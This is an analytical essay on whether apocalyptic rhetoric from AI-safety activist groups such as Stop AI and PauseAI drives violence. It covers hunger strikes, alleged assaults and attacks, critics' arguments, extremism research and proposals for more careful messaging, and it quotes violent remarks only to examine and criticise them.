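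In November 2026, protesters blockaded Anthropic's offices, and Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he listed eight conditions, including a warning that "AI might kill everyone", and promised to stop if any one of them was met. During his 2025 hunger strike, Reichstadter had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. He stopped after 30 days without an answer, saying that his body was beginning to shut down. Callender's terms were easier for Anthropic to meet, but he was still there on 2 December, his tenth day.

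A hunger strike fits awkwardly into the groups' rules. It breaks no law and obstructs nobody, so a PauseAI volunteer could hold one without violating either of the network's codes. But it may injure the striker far more seriously than a night in jail would, and it pressures the other side through that injury.

In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) saw a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Someone who fears extinction may still think that a barricade would achieve nothing, or would drive away the public whose support a pause requires, though sceptics can take the gap as a sign that the advocates do not believe their own warnings. Some forceful options are also legal. During the September argument over PauseAI US, one participant guessed that the movement was too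 gentle overall, and suggested boycotts and lawsuits against AI companies to show conviction while alienating fewer people than Elmore's attacks had.

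## The dispute over whether talk of extinction leads to violence

Techdirt reports that Stop AI's members protested under slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". According to City Journal, someone at one demonstration wore a robot costume with the OpenAI logo and pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

Kirchner said publicly in 2024 that he was committed to nonviolence, and friends told The Atlantic that they had believed him. That October he told John Sherman, host of the podcast *For Humanity*, "I'm willing to DIE for this." He added that a criminal record did not matter if everyone would soon be dead. He also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people".

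None of this calls for violence. Being willing to die does not make someone willing to kill, and Kirchner was asking a court to act. But the accusation of murder matters because most people think a bystander may use force to stop a murder in progress, though not to stop a reckless business. Stop AI used the same language when it described its blockades as an attempt to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth".

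Reichstadter went further in September 2024, writing that if society took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". The statement is hypothetical and not an instruction, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule under which members who mused about violence got a warning, and Reichstadter remained one of the group's leading figures for most of another year.

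### The critics' argument

Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter in December 2024 whether the movement was "creating the next Unabomber", meaning Theodore Kaczynski, whose mail bombs killed three people over 17 years. The argument that she and other critics make has four steps:

1. Activists present human extinction as near and almost certain.
2. If everyone is about to die, almost any act that might prevent it seems justified.
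3. Someone who is already distressed hears this and acts on it.
4. The people who spread the message therefore share responsibility for what that person does.

Weiss-Blatt argues that a speaker who rejects violence can still be at fault. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers "even without explicit calls for violence". Her example was Elmore, who urges activists in a 2024 documentary to grasp how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt granted that Elmore never advocates violence but said she "is raising the stakes about doom".

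City Journal put more weight on the people around Kirchner. It wrote that he and Stop AI together presented the "near-exact conditions necessary to create a righteous assassin", with a disaffected young man supplying the fixation and the group supplying a moral reason. The only thing missing, it wrote, was a circle of friends willing to look the other way. That is a large exception, because even if Stop AI's members gave Kirchner his reasons, they reported him to the police.

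The argument returned after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) suggests that apocalyptic framing may have become "dangerous in itself". It says that Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall after declaring that the nonviolence ship had sailed, but in Hall's account the punches came first. The article's order makes the alleged assault look like the result of a change in belief, whereas in Hall's order Kirchner may have been explaining, or excusing, something he had already done.

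Some of Stop AI's allies shared part of the critics' worry. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the AI safety movement, appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast. Earlier in 2025, Transformer reports, Torres had warned that people in that movement might start to talk about "targeted killings" to prevent extinction, a risk Torres blamed mostly on Yudkowsky's writing. That warning was about Stop AI's rivals. When the threat seemed to come from Stop AI instead, Torres denounced Kirchner's alleged conduct. Ellen, who advised Stop AI, asked people to stop attaching near-term dates to extinction, but said he knew many people who expected it soon and would never consider violence.

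### Whether the stakes would justify violence

Ellen's acquaintances count against the claim that extreme stakes seem to justify any act, because they accept the stakes but reject that conclusion. One activist, who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, complained that outsiders are often the ones who draw it, telling believers that they would be bombing AI companies if they were sincere. The activist called it a "ridiculous double standard" to blame those who warn of the risk for other people's violence, and argued that violence would backfire by discrediting the movement and giving governments a reason to suppress dissent. Governments might also start to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder.

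Yudkowsky made the fullest case against violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he published after the April attack. He argued that desperation does not make a useless act work, just as "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer" however sick the child is. In his view, a ban on superintelligence has to hold in every country, because a system built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If one researcher or company stopped, others would buy the same chips and carry on. Shutting down 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death a little, he argued, rather than save 5% of the victims.

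This argument also counts against Stop AI's blockades, which the group justified as a way to slow down a single company. But it assumes that delay is worth little, and PauseAI's whole programme is a request for more time. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had failed to distinguish two claims, that individual violence achieves nothing and that it achieves less than peaceful action. The second claim is easier to defend and is enough to make the case against violence.

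The evidence that violence backfires is weaker than either writer implies. Another commenter under the essay cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which covered experiments where people read news stories about protests. Stories about nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but stories about violent protest did not clearly raise or lower it.

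The argument that violence is ineffective also fails to rule it out for anyone who thinks they have found an exception. Zvi Mowshowitz avoided this problem in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* by writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

### What the cases show about cause

Kirchner's friends told The Atlantic that he seemed strained by his belief that smarter-than-human AI was coming soon and would almost certainly kill everyone. Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, had allegedly written that the race to build AI would probably lead to extinction. If the allegations are true, the two cases show that people who hold this belief can turn to violence, but not how often they do or whether either man would have stayed peaceful without it.

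Kirchner's case is also an awkward example of talk of extinction leading to violence, because the only violence anyone has accused him of was against a fellow activist in a dispute over money. The grievance Hall remembered was that the movement was too slow, and a campaigner for almost any cause might feel the same.

In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, addresses why so few people with grievances about AI turn to violence. Hundreds of millions of people have economic, political or personal grievances connected with AI, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over them. He argues that grievances are necessary but not sufficient for such violence. He relies on the researchers McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between radical opinions and radical action, which have different causes. Most people with radical opinions never act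 on them. He does not test his theoretical framework against data.

Stop AI had about twenty members, and one of them has been accused of assault and of wanting to kill people. That is a far higher rate than among the public, though a single case in so small a group could easily be chance. A group that asks its members to go to jail will also attract unusually intense people, so even a rate that wasn't due to chance would not show whether the group's message changed them.

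Surveys give the critics some support. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, cites research that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. But fear of technology includes worries about jobs and surveillance as well as extinction, and telling a pollster that violence can be justified is very different from committing it. The association also doesn't show whether fear leads people to support violence or whether distrustful people tend both to fear technology and to support violence.

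Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts. She cites the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end of days to justify its brutality, and a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans agreed that "we are living in the end times". The poll weakens her argument, since a belief held by so many people cannot often lead to violence. She could reply that someone who expects a company to cause the end might think he could prevent it by attacking the chief executive, while nobody can prevent divine judgement that way. If so, the danger comes less from predicting doom than from also naming a culprit, as Stop AI did when it accused OpenAI of attempted murder.

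The history of other movements only partly supports this. The activist who complained of a double standard noted that environmentalism is much older and larger than the campaign against AI, and that its extremists have mostly attacked property. The record is more violent than that suggests. Veilleux-Lepage counts 239 major arson and bomb attacks by the Earth Liberation Front from 1995 to 2010, and notes that animal rights extremists sent letter bombs to scientists. The activist conceded a closer parallel, the bombing of abortion clinics by people who said they were preventing murder. Most people who call abortion murder, however, have never attacked anyone.

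People with no apparent fear of extinction have also attacked supporters of AI. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". This kind of violence would probably continue even if campaigners stopped talking about extinction.

### Ignored grievances and the industry's own warnings

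Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, partly supports both sides. In a summary of the book for the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, he describes three fears that recur in the history of opposition to technology: the loss of livelihoods, the loss of human connection, and a threat to humanity's existence. He associates "a particularly violent strain of extremism" with the last. But he told Goldman that it is easy to conflate violent extremists with groups that want regulation or a pause, and wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. These views are consistent, because many violent opponents of technology may fear for humanity's survival even though very few people with that fear are violent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism".

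Lubrano's own warning is about ignoring people's concerns. He told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, turned to violence after others ignored theirs. Veilleux-Lepage makes a related point about extinction fears. He argues that because the harm lies in the future, the motive for violence depends on both a believable threat and a sense that legitimate ways of stopping it are closed. Critics of extinction rhetoric concentrate on the first condition, but Hall's account of Kirchner's frustration fits the second at least as well.

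Abrams (2026) argues in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that officials should answer public concerns through regulation, and that police should look for signs of violent intent instead of monitoring everyone who opposes a data centre. These measures could reduce the pressure towards violence, though a legislature might never satisfy someone who will accept only a permanent worldwide ban.

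The AI industry has done much to make the threat of extinction believable. After the April attack on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that Altman himself had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, and that his company had lobbied against laws to regulate it. If speakers share responsibility whenever a frightened listener turns violent, then Altman shares it too, which few critics of the activists would accept. They could answer that Altman never told anyone that death was certain within three years, or called his rivals murderers. That distinction is fair, but it concerns how people speak about extinction, so the critics would have to give up the broader claim that raising the subject is enough to make a speaker responsible.

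Executives also say that AI is coming whatever anyone does. Veilleux-Lepage and other experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) blame such talk for a sense of desperation. Such talk may do more harm than a prediction of danger, because it suggests to frightened people that voting and protest are pointless.

### Truth, wording and advice

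People in this dispute often confuse three questions: whether AI might kill everyone, how confidently speakers say so, and what they tell their listeners to do.

Yudkowsky rightly mocked the idea that a belief must be false because someone might use it to argue for violence. People also commonly make the opposite mistake of assuming that a true belief can't lead to violence. The activist who complained of a double standard wrote that AI's unacceptable risk is "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". A commenter replied that "unacceptable" is a judgement, and that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts. The commenter had the stronger argument. A true warning can still push someone towards violence, so those who give it have to think about its effects even if they are certain of it.

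Stop AI expressed more certainty in its slogans than Hinton, its favourite authority, did in his 20% estimate. "AI Will Kill Us All" presents death as certain and unavoidable. "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" is just as frightening, but it implies that something can still be done.

Yudkowsky recommends an international treaty that states would enforce, if necessary by bombing an illegal data centre. Critics have treated this as a call for violence. He answers that lawful force is predictable and that people can avoid it by obeying the rules, while nobody can plan around a stranger with a firebomb. Commenters asked what should happen if governments refuse to act, and one noted that the English Parliament had fought Charles I in the name of the law. Neither point justifies a lone attack, because the attacker has no parliament behind him. Kirchner's wish for a prosecutor is lawful by Yudkowsky's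 standard, while Reichstadter's remark about bullets does not mention a court.

### Proposals for speaking about extinction

After Kirchner's disappearance, Hall said that Stop AI would offer a more hopeful message. He granted that the truth was frightening, but he also wanted to stress that a different future was still possible. He suggested a global general strike, held before AI takes so many jobs that strikes lose their leverage. A strike would at least involve people whose work the companies need. But hopes can be disappointed, and a small group that promises a global strike may cause more of the frustration that Kirchner reportedly felt.

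Ellen's request to drop near-term dates would remove the deadline that makes waiting feel impossible. Stop AI's website had referred to preventing extinction "in 1-3 years", according to City Journal. But some campaigners believe such forecasts and would feel that they were hiding the most important part of the warning. The public would also still hear dates from AI executives, who predict very powerful systems within a few years.

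PauseAI avoids telling people that they will certainly die. This is more accurate, given how widely experts disagree, and it leaves frightened people some reason to keep going. But it does little to dissuade someone who considers only the number of lives at stake. A 20% chance of killing eight billion people means 1.6 billion expected deaths, and a person who would murder to prevent eight billion deaths would probably also do so to prevent 1.6 billion.

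Abrams asks the industry's leaders to be open about the risks but to base what they say on "facts and not fear". Platformer's objection to Altman applies here too, because the facts are frightening if the companies' own forecasts are right. Her advice works better against exaggeration and insults than against fear.

Sherman responded to Kirchner's disappearance by taking down the 2024 interview. A documentary he had made with Stop AI, which had drawn 60,000 views, is also no longer on YouTube or podcast platforms. Removing the recordings keeps them from new listeners, but it also makes it harder to check what Kirchner said in context. Weiss-Blatt, one of the movement's harshest critics, had saved copies of both and now decides which parts the public reads.

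Sherman, who knew Kirchner, also appealed to him in public: "Sam, do not do anything violent. Please." He warned that violence would fail and would have terrible consequences for the movement. Sherman was an awkward person to make this appeal, because the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with him earlier that year after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. Kirchner may never have seen the message, since he had left his phone and laptop behind.
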